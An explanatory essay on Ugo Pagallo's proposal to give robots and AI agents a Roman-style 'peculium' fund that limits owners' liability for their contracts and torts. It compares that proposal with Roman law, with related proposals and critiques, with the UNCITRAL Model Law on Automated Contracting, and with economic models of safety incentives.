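# Ugo Pagallo's digital peculium: a Roman model for the liability of robots and AI agents

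## What was the Roman peculium, and who first applied it to machines?

The digital peculium is a proposal about who should pay when a robot or a software agent makes a bad deal or causes harm. Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, set it out in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). He borrowed the idea from ancient Rome, where the head of a household could let a slave manage a fund of money or other property, called the peculium. The fund legally remained the master's, and for many of the slave's debts the master owed no more than it was worth. Pagallo proposes attaching a similar fund to some robots and using it to pay claims arising from their acts.

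In *Contracts*, the fourth chapter of the book, he describes two conflicting interests. People who let a machine buy, sell or negotiate for them may lose everything through its decisions, while the other party needs to know that someone will pay. The traditional rule, which Pagallo calls the robots-as-tools approach, treats the robot's acts as the acts of whoever uses it, so the user owes the full amount however erratically the machine behaves. Pagallo fears that this will make people hesitate to use robots at all. Releasing the user from liability would leave the other party with nothing to collect. A fund of known size limits the user's loss and still gives the other party something to claim against.

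### The legal terms

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. A tort is a wrong outside any contract for which the law makes someone pay compensation. Lawyers in the civil law tradition of continental Europe call this extra-contractual liability. Pagallo (2011) explains in *Killers, fridges, and slaves* that some torts require intent, while others require negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Strict liability requires no fault, and the usual example is liability for a defective product. An employer's liability for what an employee does at work is also strict, and lawyers call it vicarious because it concerns someone else's act.

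An agent deals with others on behalf of a principal, and a person who makes a contract with the principal through the agent is the counterparty. Lawyers have usually distinguished sharply between agents and tools. In *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (1992), Leon Wein, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, gives the example of a delivery driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver and the employer are liable, but the truck is not. A robot that picks its own route or price resembles both the driver and the truck. A legal person holds its own rights and duties, as humans and corporations do. The robot is not a legal person in this modern sense, and neither was a Roman slave.

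### The claims against the master

Roman jurists classed slaves as things, which masters could buy, sell and pledge. Yet slaves ran shops, managed estates and worked as bankers. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, retells one case from the tablets of the Sulpicii, a finance firm in Puteoli, near Naples. A slave called Hesicus, acting for his absent master, lent 10,000 sesterces to a grain dealer. A few days later he lent another 3,000 and took Alexandrian wheat as security. He then took over the lease of the warehouse space where the wheat was stored, which another slave let to him.

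Under the old civil law, whatever a slave acquired went to the master, but a slave could not make the master poorer, so the slave's promises did not bind him. Nor could a creditor sue the slave, who owned nothing and had no standing in court. (Children under a father's power owned nothing either. Pelloso points out that this applied even to a consul, until his father died or released him.) People therefore had little reason to deal with a slave. During the middle or late Republic, the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil lawsuits, began to grant creditors claims against the master. Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, describes these claims in *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*.

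| Claim | When a creditor could bring it | How much the creditor could recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Quod iussu* | The master had ordered or authorised the deal | The whole debt |
| *Institoria* | The master had appointed the slave to manage a shop or business, and the debt arose from it | The whole debt |
| *Exercitoria* | The master had appointed the slave captain of a ship, and the debt arose from it | The whole debt |
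| *Tributoria* | The slave traded with the peculium and the master knew | A proportional share of the trading stock and its profits |
| *De in rem verso* | The master had gained from the deal | Up to the master's gain |
| *De peculio* | The slave had a peculium, whether or not the master knew of the deal | Up to the value of the fund, less what the slave owed the master |

Claims for the whole debt rested on the master's own choice. Gaius explains that when a master ordered a deal, the other side trusted the master's credit more than the slave's. Appointing someone to run a ship or a shop implied the same consent, whether the manager was the master's own slave, someone else's or a free man. Masters could protect themselves by putting up a notice. The *Digest*, the collection of juristic writings issued by the emperor Justinian in the sixth century, required the notice to be in plain letters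 in front of the shop, in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain wore the notice away, the master was liable again. Pagallo quotes these rules at length as an early example of the openness he wants for robots.

Creditors brought *de in rem verso* and *de peculio* in a single lawsuit. The judge first asked whether the master had gained, and turned to the peculium only for what remained. Gaius imagines a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces, pays 5,000 of it to his master's creditor and spends the rest some other way. The master owes the first 5,000 in full, and the other 5,000 only up to the value of the peculium. Money spent on repairing the master's collapsing house or buying grain for his household would also have counted as gain.

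The master also collected first from the peculium, deducting whatever the slave owed to him or to others in his power. Suppose a fund is worth 10,000 sesterces, and the slave owes 4,000 to his master and 8,000 to an outsider. Under *de peculio* the outsider gets 6,000. Under *tributoria* the master shares in proportion with the other creditors, but only the trading stock is divided. The outsider holds two thirds of the claims, so he gets about 6,667 if the whole fund is stock, but only about 3,333 if half of it is. Gaius thought *de peculio* was usually the better choice, since a slave might trade with only a third or a quarter of his peculium.

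The cap could also change over time. According to Pelloso, a claim could succeed against a fund that was empty when the suit began if it held something by the time of judgment, and a creditor who recovered only part of the debt could sue again if the fund later grew. A master could not reduce his liability by emptying the fund in bad faith, because the praetor counted the missing property as still there.

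Gaius remarks that a creditor who could claim the whole debt would be foolish to take the trouble of proving that a peculium existed and was large enough. Pelloso therefore treats the action *de peculio* as a fallback for cases in which the master had neither appointed the slave nor approved the deal. For example, if a slave, on his own initiative, put an under-slave in charge of a ship, the master's liability on the under-slave's contracts was limited to the first slave's peculium.

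These rules applied to contracts. If a slave committed a wrong such as theft, the master could either pay the damages or hand over the slave.

### From slaves to software

The comparison between machines and slaves predates the legal proposals. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and Wein later based an argument about liability on the comparison. Masters were once liable for slaves as they were for any other property. When free employees replaced slaves, that reasoning no longer applied, and employers paid as a matter of policy, because they had the money. Machines that replace employees are property again, so in Wein's words automation was "bringing the conception of slavery back on the scene", and the owner's liability was returning with it. The Roman rule in his account is the one on harm,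 under which a master either surrendered the slave or paid.

Wein also wanted victims to be able to sue some machines directly. He thought a court might treat an intelligent machine as an independent contractor, whose own liability can shield the person who hired it. But a victim can't collect damages from a machine that has no assets.

In *Liability for Distributed AI* (1996), the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" to pay for harm caused by software agents. He had in mind networks where many people's programs interact and no court could single out the cause of an accident. A developer would submit an agent, and the registry would estimate its risk and charge a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence and the range of systems it could access. The registry would then put an encrypted certificate into the code, and airlines or hotels would admit only certified agents.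 If a certified agent blocked out five floors of a hotel at Christmas, the registry would pay once it found that the agent had played a part, regardless of who was at fault. Pagallo lists Karnow among those who would register machines just like corporations. The scheme looks much more like insurance, which is how Pagallo himself had described it in 2011, because the registry, rather than the agent, holds the money.

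Anthony Bellia came closer to a fund. In *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001), by Pagallo's summary, he suggested giving the machines capital.

Andrew Katz brought the peculium itself into the discussion in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. Katz, a technology lawyer and former software developer, was writing about programs that trade online. He wanted them to be able to deal with strangers, and objected that a closed exchange, whose members all sign the same framework agreement, makes trade safe but keeps out most possible trading partners. Roman slaves had dealt with strangers, and he attributed this largely to the peculium, which he likened to working capital.

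Katz's scheme is voluntary. An owner is strictly liable for everything an agent does, but can limit that liability by registering the agent and setting aside a separate fund. Anyone dealing with the agent could look up its owner, the size of the fund and the claims that might already reduce it, much as Britain's vehicle register links a car to its insurer. Katz saw that the record of possible claims would be the hard part, since every new transaction changes it. A bank or insurer would guarantee the fund. It would probably ask for the full amount as a deposit at first, then accept an annual fee for part of it once the agent's risks were better known. The limit on liability would not apply in cases of fraud or where dangerous goods killed or injured someone.

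Katz left open what had stopped a Roman master from taking the money back before judgment, and how a counterparty could know what the fund held. The praetor's rule on bad-faith withdrawals answers much of the first question. Roman law had no good answer to the second, as Gaius's remark about the difficulty of proof suggests, and Katz's register would be an improvement in that respect.

Giovanni Sartor's *Cognitive Automata and the Law* (2009) is the latest of these works. According to Pagallo, Sartor gave priority to making the machines' financial position transparent. He also argued that using such a machine resembles appointing a human agent, because the user lets another decide whether to conclude a contract and on what terms. Sartor had been interested in funding before then, since Katz already credits him with a model in which a deposit backs the agent. Several writers therefore proposed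 putting money behind a machine, but going by Pagallo's citations, Katz was the first to apply the peculium to machines.

### What Pagallo took from Katz

Pagallo took up the analogy almost at once. In a conference paper, *The human master with a modern slave?* (2010), he quoted Katz's comparison and called it instructive, but advised caution and named two flaws. Roman law was much more complex than the robotics experts who invoked it suggested, and thinking of robots as slaves encourages people to see them in human terms, which hides what is new about them. He kept the idea that the law needs other forms of responsibility for the behaviour of others, with vicarious liability as a model. He later addressed the separate moral objection to borrowing from the law of slavery.

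*Killers, fridges, and slaves* is more favorable to the peculium. Pagallo compares robots to each of the three and settles on the slave, a thing with a good deal of autonomy. He argues that robots are not killers under criminal law, because they lack the intentions that guilt requires, and that they are more than clever fridges, because they learn from experience, surprise even their designers and can act on someone's behalf. From Katz he takes the idea that a peculium limits what the owner can lose while assuring the counterparty of payment. He extends it from trading software to robots, and notes that people will often meet robots face to face, which eases the problem of anonymity that Katz's register had to solve. His motive differs somewhat from Katz's, which was market efficiency. Pagallo worried that legislation would put so much risk on owners that nobody would use robots.

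He was less sure that the model suited harm to strangers. He wrote that such cases go beyond the peculium and call for a new kind of strict liability, though the law might cap this liability at the value of the robot's fund plus compulsory insurance.

Both the 2011 paper and the 2013 chapter state that "most of the time" the master's liability stopped at the value of the peculium. Pagallo had complained of this sort of simplification in 2010. Neither Gaius nor Pelloso supports any statement about how often the cap applied, and Pelloso warns against assuming that Roman business regularly ran through the peculium. Pagallo mentions the other claims, and his main example of a trading slave is the *institor*, the appointed shop manager. But the master owed the whole of an *institor*'s debt unless a notice said otherwise. A firm that sets a robot to trade on its behalf closely resembles that master.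 Modern legislators can put a cap wherever they like, but the closest Roman precedent for a robot that its owner has deliberately put in charge of a business is full liability.

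## How would a digital peculium work when a robot makes a contract?

Pagallo reserves the fund for robots that bid, negotiate and close deals. He thinks courts can already deal with the failures of surgical robots, which work under a surgeon's control, through the existing rules on defects and negligence. The simplest trading robots in his chapter, zero-intelligence agents, make random bids and offers, limited only by a rule against trading at a known loss. They have outperformed untrained human traders in laboratory auctions, but they cope badly when many things happen at once, and markets full of them can go through bubbles and crashes. Someone who lets such a machine trade may end up with a bargain or a large debt.

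### The robots-as-tools approach

Pagallo breaks the traditional rule into four steps, with a robot R, a principal P and a counterparty C:

1. R negotiates and makes a contract with C on P's behalf.
2. R's acts count as P's acts, so the contract binds P directly.
3. P cannot escape by arguing that she never meant to make this contract, or that R made a decisive mistake.
4. If R behaved erratically, P can claim damages from its designer or producer. She must prove that R was defective, that the defect existed while the manufacturer still had control of R, and that it caused her loss.

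Step 4 is harder than it looks. Pagallo describes the case of Roland Mracek, a patient in Philadelphia who sued the maker of a surgical robot, saying it had flashed error messages and shut down. Mracek lost in 2009 because he had no expert report to prove a defect or connect it with his injuries. P would face much the same burden with a robot that had bought the wrong thing.

Pagallo rejects the reasoning behind step 2. Calling R a tool implies that P wanted the particular contract R made, as she would if she had typed the order herself. But P may not know which supplier R will choose or on what terms. This is why Sartor compared using such a machine to appointing a human agent and called it cognitive delegation. A messenger, by contrast, only carries a decision P has already made. For Pagallo, the contract binds P because she authorized R to act for her.

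P still pays on this view, but the robot's authority can have limits. In Anglo-American law, a contract outside the agent's actual or apparent authority does not bind the principal. Pagallo notes that this approach fits French and Italian law less well, because an agent there must be a legal person.

He also finds step 3 too harsh. Suppose R offers to sell a car for the price of a bicycle. C would surely realise the offer was a mistake, and a court could annul the contract if two humans had made it. Pagallo sees no reason for a different result when one side has used a robot. Finally, he objects that the traditional rule holds the principal liable for every kind of error, even when someone else was better placed to prevent it.

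### Which errors should fall on whom?

For an alternative, Pagallo turns to Samir Chopra and Laurence White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which distinguishes three kinds of error. In a specification error, the instructions do not match what the principal wanted. In an induction error, an agent with some discretion looks at contracts the principal was happy with and wrongly infers that she would accept one she objects to. A malfunction is a failure of the software or hardware. Pagallo's table shows who should bear the loss:

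| | Specification error | Induction error | Malfunction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Sometimes no |
| User | Yes | No | Sometimes no |
| Third party | No | No | Sometimes yes |

The operator runs the machine, the user deals through it, and the third party is the other party to the contract. The table combines two situations, so both the operator and the user have a "yes" under specification.

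In one situation, the operator is the principal, like a bookshop with its own sales site. If the site advertises a book far too cheaply because of a specification or induction error, a buyer may well think the price is a promotion, so the shop should bear the loss. If the site is visibly malfunctioning, the buyer can see that the price is wrong and should not be able to hold the shop to it. In the other situation, the user is the principal, like a bidder on eBay who relies on the site's automatic bidding system. She should bear losses caused by her own bad instructions, but eBay should bear those caused by induction errors because it controls the system's design. In each case, Chopra and White ask who could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost.

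Courts or legislators could adopt all of this without giving any robot a fund. The law of mistake already covers the absurd price, and the error table needs only a rule about who pays. The fund is meant to ease the fear of ruin, which Pagallo expects to put people off using robots, but he offers little evidence that it does. His examples of everyday use, such as eBay's bidding agents and airline booking systems, spread under the traditional rule, though he points out that they carry less risk than trading robots.

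### The fund and its two versions

In Rome the master granted the peculium, so the robot's owner or user would presumably fund the robot's. Before dealing with the robot, a counterparty could check what it is authorized to do and how much money is available to cover its obligations. Pagallo wants the rules to depend on the kind of business and on whether the robot acts for its owner or mediates between other people, just as Roman law had different claims for shop managers and ship captains.

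Pagallo doesn't specify how large the fund should be. For driverless cars, he expects data on accidents and their costs to determine its size, along with that of any compulsory insurance that might supplement it. The amount is harder to set for the trading robots. Earlier in the chapter, he uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty, and places these robots towards the uncertain end. Without a record of past losses, neither an owner nor an insurer can work out how much money would be enough.

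The chapter then presents two proposals. In the capped version, the owner or user remains the debtor, and the counterparty can claim from her up to the value of the fund plus any insurance. In the robot-only version, the law releases the designers, manufacturers, operators and users, and only the robot is liable, out of its own fund. Pagallo sees several advantages in this second version: the counterparty no longer has to ask whether the robot exceeded its powers or who gave it those powers, and users and operators escape liability for malfunctions and for errors of specification and induction.

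But the error table, with good reason, put specification errors on the operator or user, who can most easily prevent them. Under the robot-only version, a user who gives careless instructions loses at most what she has already paid into the fund. The capped version has the same weakness for losses above the cap, but it leaves claims against the manufacturer intact.

### A worked example

Pagallo imagines i-Jeeves, a robotic assistant that plans a professor's lecture tour of several universities. It weighs budget, travel time and the weather, then either reports back for a decision or books the flights and hotels itself.

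The following figures are invented. The professor owns i-Jeeves and has given it a fund of 10,000 euros. i-Jeeves mistakenly books rooms costing 14,000 euros at one hotel. The hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake and cannot resell the rooms, and the professor does not use them. Money from the fund counts as the professor's, and the fund pays before the insurer does.

| Rule | Professor pays | Insurer pays | Hotel loses |
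| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots-as-tools approach | 14,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped version | 10,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Capped version with 5,000 of insurance | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Capped version with the Roman deduction, if the fund owes the professor 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Roman rule if the professor ordered the booking | 14,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 14,000, because the cap only changes who bears the loss. In the fourth row, the professor takes her 2,000 out of the fund first, which leaves 8,000 for the hotel. The hotel would then be 1,000 short even with the insurance. The robot-only version gives the same figures as the capped version here, but the hotel would have no claim against the professor, and neither the hotel nor the professor could sue the manufacturer.

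The last row depends on whether i-Jeeves reports back for approval, a detail in Pagallo's description. If the professor approves the booking, she has done what a Roman master did when he authorised a deal, and she owes the full amount. The cap could protect her only when i-Jeeves books on its own. The law would therefore give owners a strange incentive not to check what their assistants are about to buy.

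It is also unclear why the hotel should lose 4,000 euros. If the professor's instructions caused the loss, Chopra and White would have her bear all of it. Pagallo's best answer is that the hotel could have looked up the fund, seen that it was too small, and asked for a deposit or the professor's confirmation.

### Full liability for an appointed agent

In his account of the peculium, Pagallo quotes the *Digest*'s rules on shop notices, but these rules belong to the *institoria*, a claim for the whole debt. A notice could forbid people to deal with the slave or set conditions for doing so, such as a pledge. It restricted the business the slave could do in the master's name but did not cap the resulting debts.

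If i-Jeeves were a travel company's booking agent, the hotel would therefore recover its 14,000 euros through this claim, however small the fund.

Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that a master who appointed a slave as manager was liable without limit, but only for deals within the tasks he had assigned. They suggest the same rule for AI. Suppose a shop's AI agent orders stock and then starts speculating in currencies. The owner would owe the full price of the stock but nothing on the currency deals, for which liability might at most shift to the producer or programmer. The peculium instead limits the amount the master owes, and one explanation that Heine and Quintavalla cite is that he had given no explicit authorisation.

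Pagallo could accept full liability for appointed agents, since he wants different rules for different robots and names several of the Roman claims himself. But the fund would then limit liability in far fewer cases, because businesses will usually appoint their trading robots deliberately.

Heine and Quintavalla mainly argue that the peculium was only one part of a larger system. The praetors introduced the claims one at a time as commerce grew, and the later ones supplemented the earlier ones. Most historians believe the capped claims came last, but one scholar, de Ligt, argues that they came first. Heine and Quintavalla think the evidence is too thin to decide. They conclude from the dispute that the order depends on whose interests the legislator puts first. A legislator who favours owners will start with a cap, so that owners can experiment without fear of bankruptcy, while one who favours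 counterparties will start with full liability and relax it later.

Heine and Quintavalla want the law on AI to offer several remedies side by side as well. For example, a person and an AI may work together so closely that nobody can tell which of them caused a breach of contract. The AI's owner would then be liable, as under *de in rem verso*, if she benefited from the collaboration.

The comparison with slaves has limits, which they acknowledge. Slaves could think and feel, and they did a far wider range of work than AI systems could in 2023, although that gap has since narrowed. The most important difference for the fund is how slaves and AI systems respond to incentives. A praetor could expect a legal remedy to affect how slaves behaved, but a remedy gives an AI system no reason to take care. Only the people who build, own or instruct the system can respond to the threat of having to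 pay, and a cap removes that threat for any loss above it.

### Izumo's narrower fund

Takashi Izumo, a legal scholar at Asahi University in Japan, has worked out the capped version in more detail. In *Digital Specific Property of Robots* (2018), Izumo described the fund as a "chrysalis", a transitional arrangement for robots that are not yet truly autonomous and should not yet be legal persons. Izumo then set out conditions for the fund in *A Study on Digital Specific Property (Digital Peculium)* (2019). The owner keeps legal title to the fund but must separate it from her other property, physically or in her accounts. Outsiders must be able to recognise it. If they can, her liability is normally limited to the fund's value.

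Pagallo's main example is a self-driving taxi with a dented bumper that takes itself to a garage. The repair would cost 1,000 dollars. The mechanic holds her phone to the taxi, and an app shows her how much money is in the taxi's fund. If the fund holds 500 dollars, she has to ask the owner before going ahead, because otherwise she normally cannot recover the rest. If it holds 10,000 dollars, she can make the repair at once, and the owner cannot refuse to pay by saying that he didn't mind the dent. An owner who plans to scrap the taxi can withdraw the money beforehand so that the mechanic will call him.

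The fund therefore works as a spending limit that both sides can see. A Roman court valued the peculium at judgment, but Izumo thinks this is too slow for automated trade. He proposes checking the balance when the parties are ready to settle, as with electronic money. But if the robot pays immediately, no debt remains for the law to cap, and an ordinary prepaid account would be enough. A legal cap matters mainly for sums that fall due later, such as a cancellation fee or damages for breach.

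Izumo makes exceptions to the cap for unjust gains and for fraud. If the garage fixes a broken engine and the owner puts the taxi back to work, the owner must pay the full bill even when it exceeds the fund. He also loses the cap if he withdraws money between the check and the payment, or if he knowingly leaves a security hole through which someone drains the fund. Owners also should not lend to their own robots, because under the Roman deduction an owner's loan could use up the whole fund. Without the deduction, the hotel in the i-Jeeves example would recover 10,000 euros instead of 8,000.

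Izumo also restricts which machines can have a fund. They must be distinct physical units, such as a taxi, a refrigerator or an automated warehouse, because the fund has to belong to something with clear boundaries. Software alone does not qualify, so an i-Jeeves that was only an app would have no fund. He rules out investment and any area in which Roman masters had unlimited liability.

This deals with the objection based on the *institoria*, but it excludes the trading programs for which Katz designed his scheme and most of the robo-traders in Pagallo's chapter. It leaves mostly routine buying and maintenance, such as a refrigerator that orders groceries within a monthly budget of 30,000 yen. The distinction is hard to maintain even for routine buying, because Izumo would also give funds to robots that reorder a shop's stock, and buying stock for a shop was an *institor*'s job.

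### How the law now attributes automated contracts

Recent international law reform has kept to the tool approach. In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that states can copy into their own legislation. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality (UNCITRAL, 2025).

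Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 covers attribution, or whose act the system's output is. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. If they have not, the act is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests identifying that person by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Article 7 leaves liability to other rules.

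The optional article 8 addresses Pagallo's complaint about obvious mistakes. It prevents a party from relying on an automated act if the other party could not reasonably have expected the act and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it. Suppose i-Jeeves had booked forty rooms for a single traveller. If the professor could not reasonably have expected this and the hotel should have realised that she didn't, the hotel could not hold her to the booking. If either condition failed, article 8 would not help her, and under ordinary contract law she would normally owe the full 14,000 euros. Article 8 does not split the loss between the two sides, as the cap does. The Model Law also does not cover claims against the company that provides the system, so it does not settle the operator's share in the error table.

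The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all states in December 2024, but it has no legal force in a state until that state enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer model statute meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the UN Model Law and other recent UN texts on electronic commerce. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms for contracts between businesses. It is a working draft for the European Law Institute, which had not approved it when it circulated in May.

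Companies that trade with each other regularly could agree that a robot's fund will cap what its owner owes. Katz wanted trading programs to reach strangers, who have no such agreement, so a state would have to create the cap for them by statute. The Model Law allows such a statute. But article 10 provides that, unless the law says otherwise, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule. The guide extends this to breach of contract.

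## Could the fund also pay for injuries to strangers?

A hotel can check a robot's fund before accepting its booking and refuse if the fund is too small. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no such choice, because she never agreed to deal with the car and may not learn how much its fund holds until after the accident. Pagallo recognises this difference at the end of his chapter on contracts. A trading robot mainly affects the people it does business with, whereas a driverless car could injure anybody. He thinks the fund could cover some injuries to strangers, such as those from road accidents, but that protecting strangers in general requires other rules.

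Pagallo compares the problem to what Roman jurists called Aquilian protection, under which people pay for the harm they cause through their own fault. Fault can be hard to assign when a machine is involved. In April 2006 a drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed in the Arizona desert after its operator switched control stations and accidentally cut off the fuel. It came within about 100 feet of two homes. Investigators blamed pilot error, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak oversight of the programme. If the drone had hit one of the homes, the family would have had several possible defendants, none of whom it had dealt with before.

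### Animals, children and employees

Pagallo keeps ordinary product liability for robots that serve as tools, including surgical robots and hazardous drones. The harder cases are robots that mix with people in daily life, such as toys, nannies and assistants like i-Jeeves. For these he applies the rules that make one person liable for another's behaviour, and he compares the robots to animals, children and employees. The choice of comparison determines what the owner can prove in defence.

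His example of a nanny is Rosey, the robot maid from the cartoon *The Jetsons*, who looks after the owner's elderly mother and harms one of her acquaintances. Suppose Rosey knocks over a visitor. Italian law would treat the owner differently under each analogy:

| If Rosey is like | The owner avoids liability by proving |
| --- | --- |
| An animal | That a fortuitous event caused the accident, meaning something outside his control that he could not have foreseen |
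| A child | That he could not have prevented the act |
| An employee | Nothing about his own care, however well he chose and supervised her |

An animal's owner cannot escape liability by showing that he was careful, but he may escape it if the visitor was reckless. Parents must convince the court that they raised the child properly and supervised it. Rosey's owner might likewise try to show that he had trained her well and installed every update. The employee analogy is the harshest because an employer can only argue that the employee did nothing wrong or that the harm had nothing to do with the job.

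Employment seems the best analogy for i-Jeeves, which carries out tasks for its owner. But an employer is liable only for an employee's wrongful acts, and it is unclear what would count as one for a robot. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, point out that negligence means little when a machine is mechanically executing an algorithm. A court would probably have to ask whether a careful human in the same job would have acted differently. The animal analogy avoids this problem because an owner's liability doesn't depend on whether the animal was negligent.

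### Two ways to extend the fund

Under all three analogies, an owner without a defence owes the full loss. Either version of the fund Pagallo describes in his chapter on contracts could change that.

Under the capped version, the owner would be strictly liable, but only up to a limit. The Rome Convention of 1952, a treaty on damage that foreign aircraft cause on the ground, already sets a limit of this kind. The aircraft's operator pays without proof of fault, up to a ceiling that rises with the aircraft's weight. For robots, a legislator could set the size of the fund according to the job, so a driverless lorry would need a much larger fund than a toy.

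The treaty is a better precedent here than the peculium, because its drafters wrote it for victims who never chose to deal with the operator. Their compensation is capped, but they no longer have to prove fault. Weight is easy to measure and gives some idea of how much damage a crash can do. A robot's job is a poorer guide, since a small kitchen robot that starts a fire can burn down a block of flats. The treaty was not a great success, however. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom ratified it, and critics thought the ceilings too low.

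Pagallo suggests the robot-only version for self-driving cars, so that users and operators would not be liable for unpredictable malfunctions. This is much harsher on an injured pedestrian than on a hotel, which can ask for a deposit before it accepts a booking. The pedestrian would lose her claims against every human and company involved, and could recover money only from a fund whose size other people had set.

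### How Rome dealt with slaves' wrongs

The Roman law of wrongs gives little support to either version. When a slave committed a wrong, the master could either pay the damages or hand over the slave, which lawyers call noxal liability. The size of the peculium normally made no difference to this liability.

Gaius defends the master's choice between paying and handing over the slave. He argues that a master should not lose more than the slave's own body through the slave's wickedness. Roman law therefore capped the master's liability for wrongs at the value of the slave, rather than the value of the peculium. A master who had known about the wrong and could have stopped it could not hand the slave over and had to pay in full.

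A modern victim would gain little from this rule, because the car that hit her may be worth nothing after the crash. But under the rule the claim also followed the slave, so a buyer took over the liability, and a freed slave became liable himself. A similar rule for robots would stop an owner from escaping a claim by selling the machine.

### Driverless cars and funds for road victims

Self-driving cars are Pagallo's main example of a fund that pays strangers. In 2013 he was especially interested in car sharing, where many people use one vehicle and it is hard to divide responsibility among its users, operators and makers. He was counting on accident data to set the size of the fund, but that data was still scarce. By 2010, according to his chapter, Google's cars had driven 230,000 kilometres with some human intervention but only 1,600 without any.

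Five years later he was less confident. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, admits there is often too little data on accidents and their costs to set insurance premiums or the size of a fund. He cites US Navy-sponsored research that warned it might be necessary to "use the first deaths to determine the level of risk". Pagallo finds this intolerable for military robots and even worse for civilian ones, and proposes controlled trials instead.

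Pagallo's other answer, compulsory insurance, has the same problem. In a 2013 chapter, he reports that insurance for scientific drone flights had come to nearly 85% of the operating cost per flight hour. If insurers can't estimate a risk, they may charge so much that owners are put off using robots, which is what Pagallo wanted the fund to prevent.

*Apples, oranges, robots* (2018) also proposes a new model for the digital peculium, the public funds that many countries have for victims of road accidents. Pagallo cites an Italian decree of 2005. Italy's fund pays when, for example, the driver has no insurance or nobody can identify the vehicle. Pagallo suggests that a digital peculium built into a car-sharing system could be the counterpart for driverless cars, and repeats the idea in *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018). *Apples, oranges, robots* concludes by recommending that new forms of liability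 be considered in both contracts and torts, with the fund for autonomous vehicles as its example, while the conclusion of *Vital, Sophia, and Co* mentions only contracts and business law.

The comparison with public funds makes the proposal more attractive but also changes the proposal. Italy's fund supplements compulsory insurance, and insurers finance it from a share of motor premiums, so a victim's compensation doesn't depend on which car hit her. If each car had its own peculium, her compensation would depend on the car. A fund shared by a whole fleet would be fairer to victims, but it would resemble Karnow's registry, with its common pool, more than a slave's peculium.

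Cars may also need such a fund less than other robots do. EU law already requires motor insurance to cover personal injuries up to at least 1.3 million euros per victim or 6.45 million per accident, whereas Rosey's owner may have no insurance.

Any fund can also run out. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, whose objection Pagallo discusses in both articles, warn that a robot with an empty account could no longer be held responsible for the harm it does, and that the threat of jail would not deter it. Pagallo replies that registries, insurance and funds are all possible remedies, and that only testing can show whether they work. The danger is greater for injuries than for contracts, because each accident the fund pays for leaves less for the next victim, who cannot check the balance beforehand as someone making a contract could. The law would at least need to require owners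 to refill the fund.

### What a cap does to victims and to safety

Suppose a driverless delivery van with a fund of 100,000 euros injures a cyclist, causing her 400,000 euros in losses. Under the capped version without insurance, she gets 100,000 and bears the other 300,000 herself. If the law also requires 300,000 euros of insurance, she recovers everything. But then the insurer pays three quarters of her compensation, and a legislator could get the same result by requiring 400,000 euros of insurance and no fund.

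The cap also affects how careful the owner is. Suppose an inspection costs 300 euros and reduces the chance of this accident by one in a thousand. It prevents 400 euros of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the owner can lose only 100,000 euros, the inspection reduces their expected loss by only 100 euros, and they will probably skip it. Insurance solves this problem only if the insurer charges less for vans that have had the inspection, or refuses to cover the others.

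Guerra and colleagues propose a different rule, which they call manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears her own loss. If both were careless, the result depends on the country's negligence rule. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. This covers accidents in which a robot meets a situation its designers did not foresee.

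They test the rule in an economic model with an operator, a victim and a manufacturer. The operator and victim each decide how careful and how active to be, and the manufacturer decides how much to spend on developing a safer robot. The expected harm is wzpL/r, where w and z are the activity levels of the operator and the victim, p is a risk factor that falls as they take more care, L is the loss from an accident and r is the manufacturer's spending. The best r for society is the square root of wzpL, the point at which the last euro spent prevents one euro of expected harm. A manufacturer that pays for every accident in which nobody was careless has reason to spend exactly this amount.

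If a cap on liability meant that the manufacturer paid only 100,000 of the cyclist's 400,000 euros, the L it faced would be a quarter as large and, other things being equal, it would spend half as much on safety. Under the robot-only version it would pay nothing, so liability would give it no reason to spend anything on safety. Owners who wanted to protect their funds might still pay more for a safe robot, but Guerra and colleagues doubt that buyers can tell how safe a robot is when they buy it.

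They prefer to put the remaining liability on manufacturers because manufacturers can pass costs on to owners more easily than owners can pass them back. A manufacturer can record how far a car drives and charge a fee per kilometre to cover the expected accidents. An owner has no similar way to make a manufacturer improve its software. The manufacturer would also want the robot to keep good records, which it could use to prove when an operator had been careless.

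In the model, people use robots too much if there is no usage fee, because careful operators pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. Pagallo, by contrast, notes that strict liability works by reducing the scale of an activity, and he fears that it will keep useful robots off the market. But he also quotes the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who argued that new activities tend to be dangerous because people have little experience of them, and that good substitutes for them usually exist. On that view, having fewer robots at first would be no great loss. The case for a cap is stronger if the robots replace more dangerous human drivers. Even then, it is hard to see why injured people should go without full compensation to encourage the use of robots, when a public subsidy could do the same job.

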